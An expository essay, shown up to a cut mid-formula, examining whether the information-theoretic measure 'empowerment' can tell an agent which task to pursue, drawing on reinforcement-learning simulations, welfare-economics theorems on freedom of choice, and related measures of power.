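# Empowerment and the choice of tasks: whether a measure of options can say what to do

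## What empowerment measures

Empowerment is a measure, drawn from information theory, of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it. Empowerment assigns each situation a number, in bits, that is larger when the agent can reliably bring about more distinguishable outcomes. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) classes it as an intrinsic motivation, a drive that works without an outside reward. Researchers disagree about whether an agent can also use this number to choose what to do.

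The proposal began with a complaint that designers have to write a new utility function for each artificial system and task, then adjust it by hand. A utility function is a scoring rule that determines which situations the system prefers. Klyubin and colleagues looked for something more general in cases where people and animals seem to want options before they have a particular goal, so that they can do many things whatever they later decide. Players of the board game Othello do better when they seek mobility, the number of moves open to them. A chimpanzee with high status has a wider choice of mates, and money lets a person take up more activities.

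The definition of empowerment uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. An agent is whatever makes the choices, such as an animal, a robot or a program. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the agent's square on a grid. An action is a move the agent can make in a state. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. A reward is a number that a designer attaches to what happens, and the usual aim of learning is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The transition kernel gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. Empowerment depends on the states, the actions and the transition kernel but not on reward, and one can compute it before the agent has a policy.

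### The definition

Take an agent in state s that is about to carry out n actions in a row. Write A for the sequence of actions and S′ for the state that the agent observes after the last of them. The n-step empowerment of s is then

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences and I is mutual information. The number n is the horizon. Klyubin and colleagues wrote the formula with the agent's sensor reading in the place of S′, and the two versions agree when the sensor shows the whole state.

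Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information theorists measure uncertainty by entropy, written H. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands the same way nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, as Leslie (2012) notes in *Capacity of the Binary Symmetric Channel*. In these terms

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

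The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the result when the observer does not know which actions the agent chose. It is large when the agent's choices spread over many results. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the actions, and it is large when the world is noisy. Empowerment is high only when the first term is large and the second is small.

Taking the maximum over p(a) turns mutual information into channel capacity. A channel is anything that takes in a signal and puts out a possibly corrupted version of it, such as a telephone line or a disk drive. MacKay (2003) explains in the textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* that a channel's capacity is the highest rate at which one can communicate through it with as small a probability of error as one likes. Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent's surroundings as a channel,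 with the action sequence as the input and the later observation as the output. Mutual information depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal, but capacity depends only on the channel, so the measure is unaffected by which actions the agent usually takes.

When the transition kernel is noisy, researchers usually compute the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences, then repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average. The number of sequences grows fast. Five possible actions at each of five steps already give 3,125 sequences.

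### Small cases

Suppose an agent has four actions, and each always leads to a different state. If the agent chooses among them with equal probability, the four states are equally likely, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty about the result. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty. The agent's empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

If two of the four actions lead to the same state, three distinguishable results remain, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The maximum in the formula matters here because an agent that used its four actions equally would land in the shared state half the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, it has to give each result a probability of one third. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give a more extreme example, in which 99 of 100 actions have the same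 outcome and the last has a different one. Using all 100 equally yields less than a tenth of a bit, but empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for a choice between two actions with different outcomes.

Empowerment is 0 bits if the result does not depend on the action, however many actions there are. It is still 0 if a thousand different results can occur at random, with odds the agent cannot change.

Finally, consider an agent with two actions, left and right, each of which produces the other's result 10% of the time. When the agent uses both equally, the result has 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the action is known, 0.47 bits remain. The difference is about 0.53 bits, the figure MacKay gives for a communication channel that flips one binary digit in ten.

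So empowerment counts outcomes that the agent can both distinguish and control. Without noise, the count is literal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an overview of the first years of this research, that in a deterministic world the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable states. With noise, the "number of options" is no longer a literal count. Jung and colleagues speak of the *effective* number of successor states, which is 2 raised to the power of the empowerment in bits. For the unreliable choice between left and right, it is about 1.44. Positive empowerment also doesn't mean that the agent can be sure of getting a particular outcome on a given attempt. The guarantee of near-perfect communication applies to long coded messages, in which later signals make up for errors in earlier ones. An agent that needs the left-hand result on one particular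 occasion still has a one in ten chance of failing.

An agent's empowerment depends on what it observes as well as what it can do. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid, where it could step in four directions or stand still. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 (2.32 bits) for one step and log₂ 61 (5.93 bits) for five. An immovable box blocks some routes and lowers five-step empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then control the box's position as well as its own. But if the agent's sensor does not register the pushable box, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box.

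In *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv illustrate the underlying difficulty with the example of a book. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right produce one outcome if only the visible page counts, and two if the feel of the hands also counts. They let the agent's sensors determine which outcomes count as different, but when a modeller writes down the state space by hand, the modeller makes that choice.

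The horizon is another choice, and it can reverse the ranking of states. Jung and colleagues analyzed a world with three states and two actions, where the agent cannot leave state 3. The table gives the effective number of outcomes they computed for each starting state.

| Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
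| State 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

State 3 is an absorbing state, which means the agent can never leave it. Its effective number is 1, or 0 bits, and this is how models of empowerment usually represent death. The order of the other two states depends on n. State 2 has higher empowerment at one step, and state 1 has higher empowerment at every longer horizon, by a margin that shrinks as the horizon grows. The definition doesn't determine which n is right. One can also compute empowerment over skills instead of single actions. A skill is a policy with a rule for when it stops. The reinforcement-learning literature calls this an "option", but here that word keeps its everyday sense.

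### Measuring empowerment and maximizing it

Empowerment assigns a number to a state, and an agent needs a separate rule to turn such numbers into behaviour. Klyubin and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what an agent could do, as opposed to what it does. Salge and colleagues add that the distribution p(a) that achieves the maximum differs from the behaviour of an agent that seeks empowerment. That distribution is part of calculating the measure, and describes how the agent would act if its only purpose were to make the later state as informative as possible about its actions. Under a common greedy rule for behaviour, the agent predicts where each available action leads, computes the empowerment there, and takes the action with the highest value.

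Jung and colleagues suggest where such a rule would lead with a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, which has to collect a passenger at one of four stops and drop the passenger at another. They computed three-step empowerment for the states of this world and set no reward for deliveries. Squares in the centre generally score higher than corners because the taxi can go more ways from them. The subgoals of the taxi's job also stand out. A stop scores higher when a passenger is waiting there, and the destination scores higher when the passenger is in the car, because picking up and dropping off are additional ways to change the state.

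This looks encouraging for deriving tasks from a measure of options, but part of the effect comes from how the simulation handles a delivery. A successful drop-off ends the episode and puts the taxi back in the middle of the grid, and Jung and colleagues attribute the larger gain at the destination to that jump. If the taxi had stayed at the kerb, the destination would presumably have stood out less, even though the passenger would have been served just as well.

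An agent can try to raise its own empowerment, as in the work on grids and taxis, or someone else's, such as that of a person it assists. Both are possible because the formula refers to one set of actions and one set of observations, which need not belong to whoever evaluates it. Klyubin and colleagues noted that an outside process, such as an evolutionary search, can compute the empowerment of an agent that has no notion of the concept. The two objectives can conflict. A robot that keeps the only key to a storeroom controls more outcomes and leaves the person with fewer, so an argument for one objective does not automatically support the other.

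### Local, universal and task-independent

The case for empowerment as a guide to action rests on three properties that Salge and colleagues claim for it, which are that it is local, universal and task-independent. It is local because the calculation needs only the dynamics around the agent's present state, not a map of the whole world or a long record of experience. It is universal because it applies to anything that can be described as actions with probabilities of later observations, so the same formula covers a bacterium in a sugar solution and a person with a bank account. It is task-independent because the calculation includes no goal, reward or judgement about what the actions or states mean.

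The last claim is true of the formula, since one can compute every figure above without knowing what any of the agents was trying to achieve. Salge and colleagues make an exception for "minor niche-dependent parameters", which seem to include the horizon and the choice of sensor. But these may not be minor. In the three-state world, changing the horizon changes which state has the highest empowerment, and on the grid, the squares near a pushable box have higher empowerment than the rest only if the agent's sensor registers the box.

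Even with those parameters fixed, the measure counts outcomes equally, however useful they are. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. The flash adds to its empowerment whether or not it serves any purpose. Conversely, Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that maximizes empowerment will not seek out the state somebody wants the agent to reach if that state is not a highly empowered one. Klyubin and colleagues offered their principle as a rule of thumb for an agent that does not know what to do, and summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Everything else is no longer equal once the agent has a task. And if a state has the same empowerment whatever the task, it is hard to see how empowerment could determine which task the agent should take up.

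## The objection that counting options does not choose a task

Empowerment can guide behaviour to some extent. In the simulations of *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), agents followed the greedy rule, with a horizon of 15 actions, in a world of movable blocks with a stream of lava running through it. The agents had no goal, yet nearly all of them immediately used blocks to build a bridge over the lava, which opened up the other side of the world. They also avoided dying, because a dead agent has zero empowerment. After the bridge, their behaviour diverged. One agent built an island in the lava and another dug tunnels.

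A serious critic accepts results like these, and agrees that empowerment ranks states and that an agent can act on the ranking. But the critic denies that the agent can use the ranking to choose a task, meaning a goal together with the constraints to respect while pursuing it. For example, knowing that a bridge is useful for many tasks isn't enough to determine which of them the agent should cross it to carry out.

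The mathematics supports the critic. Channel capacity depends on the probabilities that connect actions to results, and swapping the names of the results does not change it. Suppose that every result s′ becomes σ(s′), where σ is a permutation, a rule that swaps labels one for one. Entropy is a function of probabilities alone, so H(S′ | s) and H(S′ | A, s) keep their values. Their difference is therefore unchanged for every distribution over actions, and so is the maximum. If a doctor can bring about either "the patient recovers" or "the patient dies", swapping the two labels throughout the table of probabilities leaves the doctor's empowerment the same, because the calculation does not include anything that makes one result better than the other.

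### Ties, silence and irrelevance

Three complaints follow from this, one of which concerns ties between states. Suppose an agent in a corridor can enter a library, where it can take any one of eight books, or an armoury, where it can take any one of eight weapons. Every attempt succeeds, and each item leaves the agent in a different state, so empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, in both rooms. An agent that seeks the highest empowerment has no reason to enter one room rather than the other, although reading and fighting are very different.

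Even if exact ties are rare, the difference that breaks a tie can be irrelevant to the agent's task. Adding a ninth weapon raises the armoury's score to log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits, and the agent goes there whether it has to pass an examination or defend a village. A longer horizon may separate the rooms in a more relevant way, if what the agent learns from a book lets it do more things later. But two rooms that lead to equally many outcomes at every horizon will always tie, whatever those outcomes are.

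Another complaint is that empowerment does not determine what the agent should do within a state. When the agent is in the library, the distribution that attains channel capacity gives each of the eight books a probability of 1/8, because there is no noise. If the agent instead took one favourite book half the time and divided the other half equally among the remaining seven, the mutual information would drop to about 2.40 bits. If it always took the favourite, the mutual information would be 0. The calculation therefore gives no reason to take one book rather than another, and any settled preference reduces the mutual information below its maximum.

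When there is noise, the distribution isn't always uniform, but the departures depend on how reliable the actions are, not on what they are for. Suppose an agent can leave a switch off, which always works, or try to turn it on, which works half the time. The mutual information is greatest, at about 0.32 bits, when the agent tries to turn the switch on 40% of the time. That percentage is the same whether the switch controls a lamp or a ventilator.

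An agent that follows the greedy rule compares the empowerment it would have after taking each book, rather than acting on this distribution. If all eight books lead to equally many options, the agent faces another tie. If one book leads to more options than the others, the agent takes it, even when it needs a different book for the work at hand.

The last complaint is that empowerment gives irrelevant differences as much weight as important ones. If the library also has a light switch by the door, which the agent can set independently of which book it takes, there are 16 distinguishable results and empowerment rises from 3 bits to 4. Eight more books would have added as much, even if they contained the only known treatments for eight diseases and the light was useless. The modeller can leave the switch out of the state space, but then the judgement that the light doesn't matter comes from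 the modeller, not from empowerment.

These complaints need different fixes. Looking further ahead may break some ties, but it does not by itself stop a light switch from counting as much as eight books. Deleting the switch does not determine which book the agent should read. Weighting the outcomes could address all three problems by making valuable outcomes count for more and trivial ones for little. But this requires a source for the weights, and empowerment was attractive partly because it did not need them.

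### What researchers concede

The objection applies to a use of empowerment that Salge and colleagues propose. One of their two main motivations for the concept is to create artificial agents that can decide what to do without a specific task for every situation. Their more guarded hypothesis about living things is that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximizing empowerment "in absence of specific goals". They introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is better to own one, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment gives a plausible account of that judgement, but the judgement does not determine whether to open a bottle tonight.

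Some of the clearest concessions come from people who work on the measure. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani say that the original definition does not depend on any goal from outside the measure. Like Salge and colleagues, they accept that the most empowered state is not always the desired one, but they add that the two coincide in "unexpectedly many cases". For instance, an agent that maximizes empowerment will balance a pendulum or a bicycle upright, as a designer would usually want. But they also say that survival forces organisms into activities that empowerment maximization cannot express and that require explicit goals. They therefore built a variant, goal-directed empowerment, which considers only ways of acting that do well enough at a separately specified goal.

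*Active Inference* (2026) repeats an example from Polani, one of the three researchers who introduced empowerment, that also supports the objection. A footballer with the ball has a great deal of potential control over where it goes next. But in front of an open goal, a player who prefers to score has only one thing to do, so the player's actual empowerment is smaller. The player shoots because of that preference, which isn't part of the count of places the ball could go.

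Other researchers have stated versions of the objection more briefly. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes empowerment as an intrinsic motivation that does not specify how an agent should act to achieve specific goals, and cites extensions that add a reward. This is close to the complaint that empowerment does not select among the options within a state, but it does not mention ties or trivial differences.

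Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, complain that the measure has no clear interpretation in terms of a person's capability to attain goals. Their concern is how an AI system should support people's power, and they propose a different measure for the purpose:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals g that a person might have. C_g(s) is the probability that the person attains g from state s, with a discount for delay, and ζ is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably. The formula includes goals but does not favour any of them. Heitzig and Potham adopt a neutrality axiom, under which power depends on how attainable the goals are and not on which goals they are, because they do not want the AI system to rely on guesses about people's actual goals. A person who can attain any one of k goals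 for certain has log₂ k bits of power. If each book and each weapon corresponds to one possible goal, the library and the armoury both score 3 bits again. A measure can therefore include goals, which empowerment is criticised for leaving out, and still be open to the separate complaint that it treats them all alike.

### A theorem about freedom of choice

Welfare economists faced much the same problem before anyone had defined empowerment. Economists usually value a set of options by the best option in it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, who would most like to be a civil engineer. On the usual view, she is equally well off whether civil engineering is the only occupation open to her or one of many. An economist who thinks Jill loses something when it is the only one needs a way to compare sets of options that takes the unchosen ones into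 account.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) considered how to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer, and proposed three axioms. Here A, B and C are finite, non-empty sets from which a person can have any one option by choosing it. The ranking must also be transitive, so if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.

**Indifference between singleton sets.** For any options x and y, the sets {x} and {y} offer equal freedom. The thought is that a person with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is.

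Under **strict monotonicity**, the set {x, y} offers more freedom than {x} if x and y are different. A person who gains a second option goes from having no choice to having some.

**Independence.** If x belongs to neither A nor B, then adding x to both sets does not change whether A offers at least as much freedom as B.

Each axiom has some appeal if the aim is to measure choice itself. But Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only way to satisfy all three is to rank sets by the number of options they contain.

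The proof has two parts. The first shows that sets of equal size must tie. Take four different options a, b, c and d. By indifference, {a} ties with {c}, and adding b to both sides gives a tie between {a, b} and {b, c}. Likewise {b} ties with {d}, and adding c gives a tie between {b, c} and {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ties with {c, d}. The same reasoning extends the result from pairs to sets of three, then four, and so on.

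The second part shows that a larger set must rank higher. Suppose A has more options than B. Choose a subset F of A the same size as B, so that F ties with B. Take an option f in F and an option g in A but not in F. By strict monotonicity, {f, g} ranks above {f}. Adding the rest of F to both sides, one option at a time, shows that F with g added ranks above F. Repeating this for every other option in A but not in F shows that A ranks above F, and therefore above B.

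In a world without noise where the agent observes the whole state, empowerment ranks sets of reachable states by size, so it satisfies all three axioms and the theorem applies directly. Any subtler ranking that separates the library from the armoury must break at least one of the axioms. The theorem assumes that people get whatever they choose, so it doesn't cover noisy worlds, but the argument about swapping labels does.

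Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle" in their abstract. One can therefore read their theorem as a warning that at least one of the three plausible axioms must be rejected.

### Sen's objection and the axiom to reject

Amartya Sen attacked the indifference axiom with an example about going home from the office, which Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2004) quote in their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*. In one case Sen can only hop home on one leg, and in the other he can only walk. Each case leaves him one option, so under the axiom they offer equal freedom. Sen, who would much rather walk, thought it absurd to say that both gave him the same effective freedom. He concluded that the "idea of effective freedom cannot be disassociated from our preferences."

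Empowerment leads to the conclusion that Sen found absurd, because his two cases both score 0 bits if each has one possible result. Someone who may either walk or hop has 1 bit of empowerment. Sen's example counts against this figure too, since a person who can already walk home gains little or nothing from permission to hop.

Before the theorem appeared, Sen (1987) had made the general point in *Freedom of Choice*, arguing that any overall measure of a person's capabilities, the things the person is able to do or be, must give them relative weights, and that this problem is "inescapably evaluational". But the same lecture helps a defender of counting by separating the extent of a person's freedom from its importance for the person's well-being and from its relevance to which actions are right. Someone could accept that the library and the armoury offer the same amount of choice but deny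 that they are equally good places to go. On that view, 3 bits is a correct measurement of both rooms, but the measurement alone is not enough to decide where to go.

A critic who wants a ranking that can guide action should reject indifference between singleton sets. Foster relaxes the other two axioms in turn and shows that weakening them does not help much. If an additional option must never reduce freedom but need not increase it, only two rankings remain, one that counts options and one on which all sets tie. If we also require independence only when an option is added to both sets, and not when one is taken away, we allow rankings that count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. The library and the armoury still tie on all these rankings, because each has eight options and single options are interchangeable.

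A further argument against indifference does not depend on one person's tastes. Jones and Sugden, who introduced the axiom nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu, called an option significant if a reasonable person in the agent's position might strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. It seems natural that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk home than hop. Adding walking to a set that contains only hopping then increases freedom, while adding hopping to a set that contains only walking leaves it unchanged. Both additions produce the same set, so walking alone must offer more freedom than hopping alone, which contradicts indifference.

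Sugden later offered a different explanation, arguing that adding an obviously superior option can leave a person with less real choosing to do, because the decision no longer takes any thought. This is a fair point if freedom matters because choosing develops a person's judgement. It is less relevant to an agent deciding what to pursue, which would benefit greatly from an obviously superior option.

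But anyone who rejects indifference has to say which single outcomes are better than others. Sen would consult the person's own preferences, and Jones and Sugden would consult those of reasonable people. An artificial agent with no goals has no preferences to consult, and a designer who supplies some is back to writing a utility function. Foster treats counting as a response to having very little information. In his view, the criticism that counting ignores quality has little force if there is no other information, but is much stronger when the agent's preferences are available.

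A defender of empowerment could try to rank single outcomes by what each makes possible next, without appealing to preferences. Someone who hops home may arrive with a sore leg and be able to do less that evening than someone who walked. The walker would then have more empowerment on arrival, even though neither journey involved a choice along the way. But this would not fully answer Sen's objection, since he would presumably still rather walk if both journeys left him equally fit.

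## The reply that neutrality between tasks is the purpose

A defender of empowerment can agree that it does not specify a task but deny that this is a defect. On this view, empowerment measures how well prepared an agent is for goals it does not have yet. Salge and colleagues treat having options as a proxy for "preparedness", and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. Most people would rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned, even if they haven't decided what to do with the money or the freedom.

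Salge and colleagues also explain why evolution might have produced such a preference. An animal that burns itself moves away because it feels pain, which is a good enough substitute for calculating how the injury will affect its chances of survival. Natural selection gives sparse feedback, so it could hardly have prepared organisms separately for every situation they might meet, but a general drive to keep options open would help in many of them. Salge and colleagues therefore hypothesize that organisms without specific goals act as if they were maximizing empowerment. A hungry animal eating the food in front of it has a specific goal, so it is not a counterexample. They do not claim that animals calculate channel capacity, and they say that the research so far is not a conclusive argument for the hypothesis.

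If the purpose is preparation, the argument about swapping labels no longer looks like a criticism. An agent with no idea which results it will want has no reason to prepare for some more than others, so its score should not depend on what the results are. The tie between the library and the armoury would be correct for an agent that is equally likely to face an examination or an attack. The tie doesn't help the agent choose a room, but the agent loses nothing in expectation by picking either.

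### When counting is the right way to prepare

This defence works exactly in one simple case. Suppose there is no noise and the agent will later want exactly one of N possible outcomes, each equally likely. In a state from which the agent can reach k of these outcomes, the probability that it can attain its goal is k/N. Empowerment is log₂ k, which also rises with k, so the state with the highest empowerment gives the agent the best chance of attaining its goal.

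Counting reachable outcomes can fail if some goals are more likely than others. Suppose an agent can reach six outcomes from one state, with a 0.2 probability that its later goal will be among them. From another state it can reach three different outcomes, with a probability of 0.7. Empowerment is 2.58 bits in the first state and 1.58 bits in the second. An agent that maximizes empowerment goes to the first state, even though it is 3.5 times as likely to be able to reach its later goal from the second.

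When actions are noisy, more empowerment can go with a lower chance of success, even if all goals are equally likely. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want a lamp on or off and has one attempt. With the unreliable switch described earlier, which turns on only half the time, the agent succeeds 75% of the time. With a second switch, either action produces the wrong result 20% of the time, so the agent succeeds 80% of the time. But the first switch gives 0.32 bits of empowerment and the second only 0.28. The rankings differ because empowerment is a channel capacity, which is a rate over many uses, while this agent has only one attempt.

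The result of assuming equal probabilities also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. The library has 16 outcomes if its light switch is counted, and the armoury has 8, so treating all 24 as equally likely goals gives the library two-thirds of the probability. Without the switch, the library's share falls to one half, even though the switch is no evidence that the agent will need to read instead of fight.

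### Waiting in the middle

In many worlds an agent can reach any outcome eventually, and what matters is how long it takes. Jung and colleagues argue that maximizing empowerment is useful in these worlds too, because it places the agent approximately where the expected distance to a randomly chosen goal is smallest. They compare the agent to a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the penalty taker and so stands in the middle of the goal.

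The claim holds in a corridor of nine squares where the agent can step left, step right or stay still. The average distance to a random square is 2.22 steps from the middle square, 3.22 from the second square and 4 from the first. In four steps the agent can reach nine, six and five squares respectively, so its empowerment is 3.17, 2.58 and 2.32 bits. The middle square has the highest empowerment and is also the best place to wait, because its average distance to a random square is the shortest.

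But the match depends on the horizon. With a horizon of one, the agent can reach three squares from every square except the two ends, so the middle is no better than the second square. With a horizon of eight, it can reach all nine squares from anywhere, so empowerment is 3.17 bits throughout the corridor. Salge and colleagues call this second case the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent sees no important differences between situations.

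Some evidence suggests that the relationship holds in less artificial layouts. In a maze of ten squares by ten, Klyubin and colleagues found that the agent could reach between 11 and 46 squares in five steps, depending on where it started. Squares with higher empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv later studied a set of random networks and a world with a pushable box. In both, they found strong indications that empowerment, a local measure, reflected closeness centrality, a standard global measure of how near a point in a network is to all the others.

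This result is useful because an agent can calculate empowerment from its immediate surroundings, whereas it needs a map to calculate the average distance to every possible goal. However, Salge and colleagues wrote in their overview that nobody had worked out in general when the relationship holds. It fails in the box world if the box is beyond the agent's horizon. The surroundings can represent the whole world only if the rest of the world is fairly similar.

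The argument also requires the goal to be random. Suppose the agent in the corridor will need to be at the left end 80% of the time, and the other eight squares share the remaining 20% equally. The expected distance to its goal is 3.6 steps from the middle and 0.9 from the left end, so the most empowered square is a poor place to wait. A goalkeeper who knows which way the kicker prefers may do better off-centre. Jung and colleagues add the condition that the agent wants to minimize the number of steps. If some actions should be penalized more than others, they say, someone has to specify the rewards explicitly.

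### Putting weights on future goals

Economists have also studied how to prepare for unknown goals. David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one of them later, like someone who books a restaurant today and orders next week. He asked what follows if the person's ranking of sets meets two conditions. First, adding options never makes a set worse. Second, if adding certain options to a set does not improve it, adding them to any larger set that contains it does not improve the larger set either.

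Kreps proved that a complete and transitive ranking of finite sets meets these conditions exactly when one can represent it by a formula of this form:

V(A) = Σᵢ max over x in A of uᵢ(x)

Each i is a taste that the person might have later, and uᵢ(x) is the value of option x to a person with that taste. The formula takes the value of the best option in the set for each taste and adds up these values. The person therefore acts as if they were unsure what they will want.

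Unlike Pattanaik and Xu, Kreps did not assume that all sets with a single option are equally good. His formula can rank walking home above hopping home, and it can treat permission to hop as worthless to someone who can already walk, so it avoids the conclusions that Sen rejected. Counting is the special case in which each option has one taste that values only that option, and all the tastes have equal weight. V(A) is then proportional to the number of options in A. If the weights are instead the probabilities of the goals, the earlier set of three outcomes scores 0.7 and the set of six scores 0.2, so the formula ranks them correctly.

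The theorem shows that suitable weights exist for a person whose ranking meets the conditions, but it does not determine them without such a ranking, so we can't use it to work out weights for an artificial agent that doesn't yet prefer some sets of options to others. The formula also doesn't separate how likely a taste is from how much it matters, since doubling either has the same effect on the sum.

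A measure from AI safety research has a similar structure. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner discussed his work on "power", understood as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. His formal measure, POWER, is an average over a distribution of goals. In outline, and leaving aside adjustments for time, it is

P(s) = Σ_g w(g) V_g(s)

where w(g) is the probability of goal g, and V_g(s) is the most that an agent starting in state s could achieve if g were its goal. Like Kreps's formula, it finds the best the agent could do for each goal before combining the results. Both can distinguish important goals from trivial ones, provided that someone supplies the weights. A uniform distribution over goals is itself a choice of weights, and it raises the same question about how to divide up the possibilities as equal probabilities did for the library.

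A defender of neutrality could answer that the exact weights often don't matter, and Turner's work offers some support. He designed a method that gives an agent a goal but penalizes it for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly generated goals. In one test, the agent could push a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer route around it. Turner hoped that an agent that stayed able to do many random things would also stay able to do what its designers really wanted. He said follow-up work in larger environments got good performance with only one random goal. He explained informally that the ability to do one thing often correlates with the ability to do another. For example, an agent that dies can achieve neither of two goals, and one that becomes faster can probably achieve both more easily.

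If an agent can do at least as well from state X as from state Y for every possible goal, then X scores at least as high as Y whatever the weights. The weights matter only when X is better for some goals and worse for others. Staying alive rarely involves such a trade-off, but choosing between the library and the armoury does if the agent cannot visit both. Turner himself expects methods of this kind to have "a lot of trouble" when an agent must quickly make irreversible choices that depend on the true goal. Neutrality therefore works best for choices that are good for almost every task, and those choices give the least guidance about which task to take up.

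### What agents do without a set task

Some experiments nevertheless seem to show empowerment selecting a task. Jung and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in a single swing. The agent knew how the pendulum moved and could choose among five levels of force. It followed the greedy rule with a horizon of three actions, so it considered 125 sequences. It swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, brought it upright and kept it there. A controller that Jung and colleagues had optimized for this job behaved almost identically. With the same horizon, an agent in another simulation kept a bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. Many of the failures started in positions from which recovery was physically impossible.

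Jung and colleagues point out that these are all "survival-type scenarios", in which the agent does well by staying away from states where it would lose control. A fallen bicycle, for example, is in an absorbing state. So although nobody told the agents to balance anything, their success doesn't show that they found the task themselves. If the task had been to hold the pendulum at an oblique angle, maximizing empowerment would not have achieved it. Jung and colleagues consider that an unnatural task if nothing else is specified. This is fair, but people usually have tasks because something else is specified, such as what they need the pendulum for, and that can't be worked out from its physics.

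The designers also influenced the results in less obvious ways. Jung and colleagues looked for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect in each experiment, and they set the noise level by trial and error. In a third simulation, they used an acrobot, a two-link robot that moves like a gymnast on a high bar. Its two basic actions could swing it up but could not hold it in a handstand, so they added a ready-made balancing action that works only near that position. With a horizon of five, the agent swung the acrobot up and balanced it. The balancing action could not have produced the swing, so empowerment was partly responsible for the result, but the designers had decided in advance that a handstand was worth holding.

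Another experiment shows more directly what an agent loses by not knowing its task. Jung and colleagues had the agent learn how the pendulum moves while trying to maximize empowerment. They compared it with RMAX, a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose goal was to get the pendulum upright as quickly as possible and keep it there. The empowerment agent settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps, whereas RMAX needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the state space. The difference in speed isn't due to empowerment alone, because the two agents also used different methods to learn the dynamics. When judged on RMAX's goal, the empowerment agent's final score was about 56, against 78 for RMAX. One would expect a lower score from an agent that prepares well for a goal without being told what it is.

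The bridge over the lava in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* looks even more like a chosen project. In a world of five by six by five blocks, lava separated the small area where the agent started from a larger one. For each of its 12 possible actions, the agent simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different locations where they ended. This count was its estimate of the empowerment the action would lead to. To build the bridge, the agent had to pick up a block, carry it to the lava and put it down. Each step seems to have raised the count, so the agent could complete the project without having the goal of reaching the far side.

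The paper does not give the exact number of agents that built the bridge first, but their near-agreement makes sense. The bridge gives access to new places without cutting off the old ones, so it is useful for almost any task that involves going somewhere. It is less clearly useful for other tasks. The agents counted only their own location when they compared outcomes, so a bridge that improved only the view would not have raised their score. The agents may have diverged afterwards because the remaining projects, such as staircases and holes, offered smaller gains in empowerment.

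The islands and tunnels come from another experiment in the same paper, in which lava slowly spread across a world of 8 by 3 by 7 blocks. No agent died in about 50 trials. Most commonly, the agent stood on a small island of blocks. The next most common response was to dig a network of tunnels and seal the entrance, and some agents stopped the lava with dams and trenches. All the agents started in the same position and followed the same rule, so the differences came from the random sampling of action sequences. Early on, the estimates for the available actions all lay between 55 and 65 reachable locations, close enough for sampling error to change their order. Empowerment was not neutral between the results, since the tunnels gave more options than the islands, but the greedy rule compared only the next actions and not whole strategies.

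Another comparison suggests that even the behaviour an agent shows while it has no task depends on which neutral measure it uses. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to go through as wide a variety of future actions and states as possible. It maximizes the expected value of

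Σₜ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

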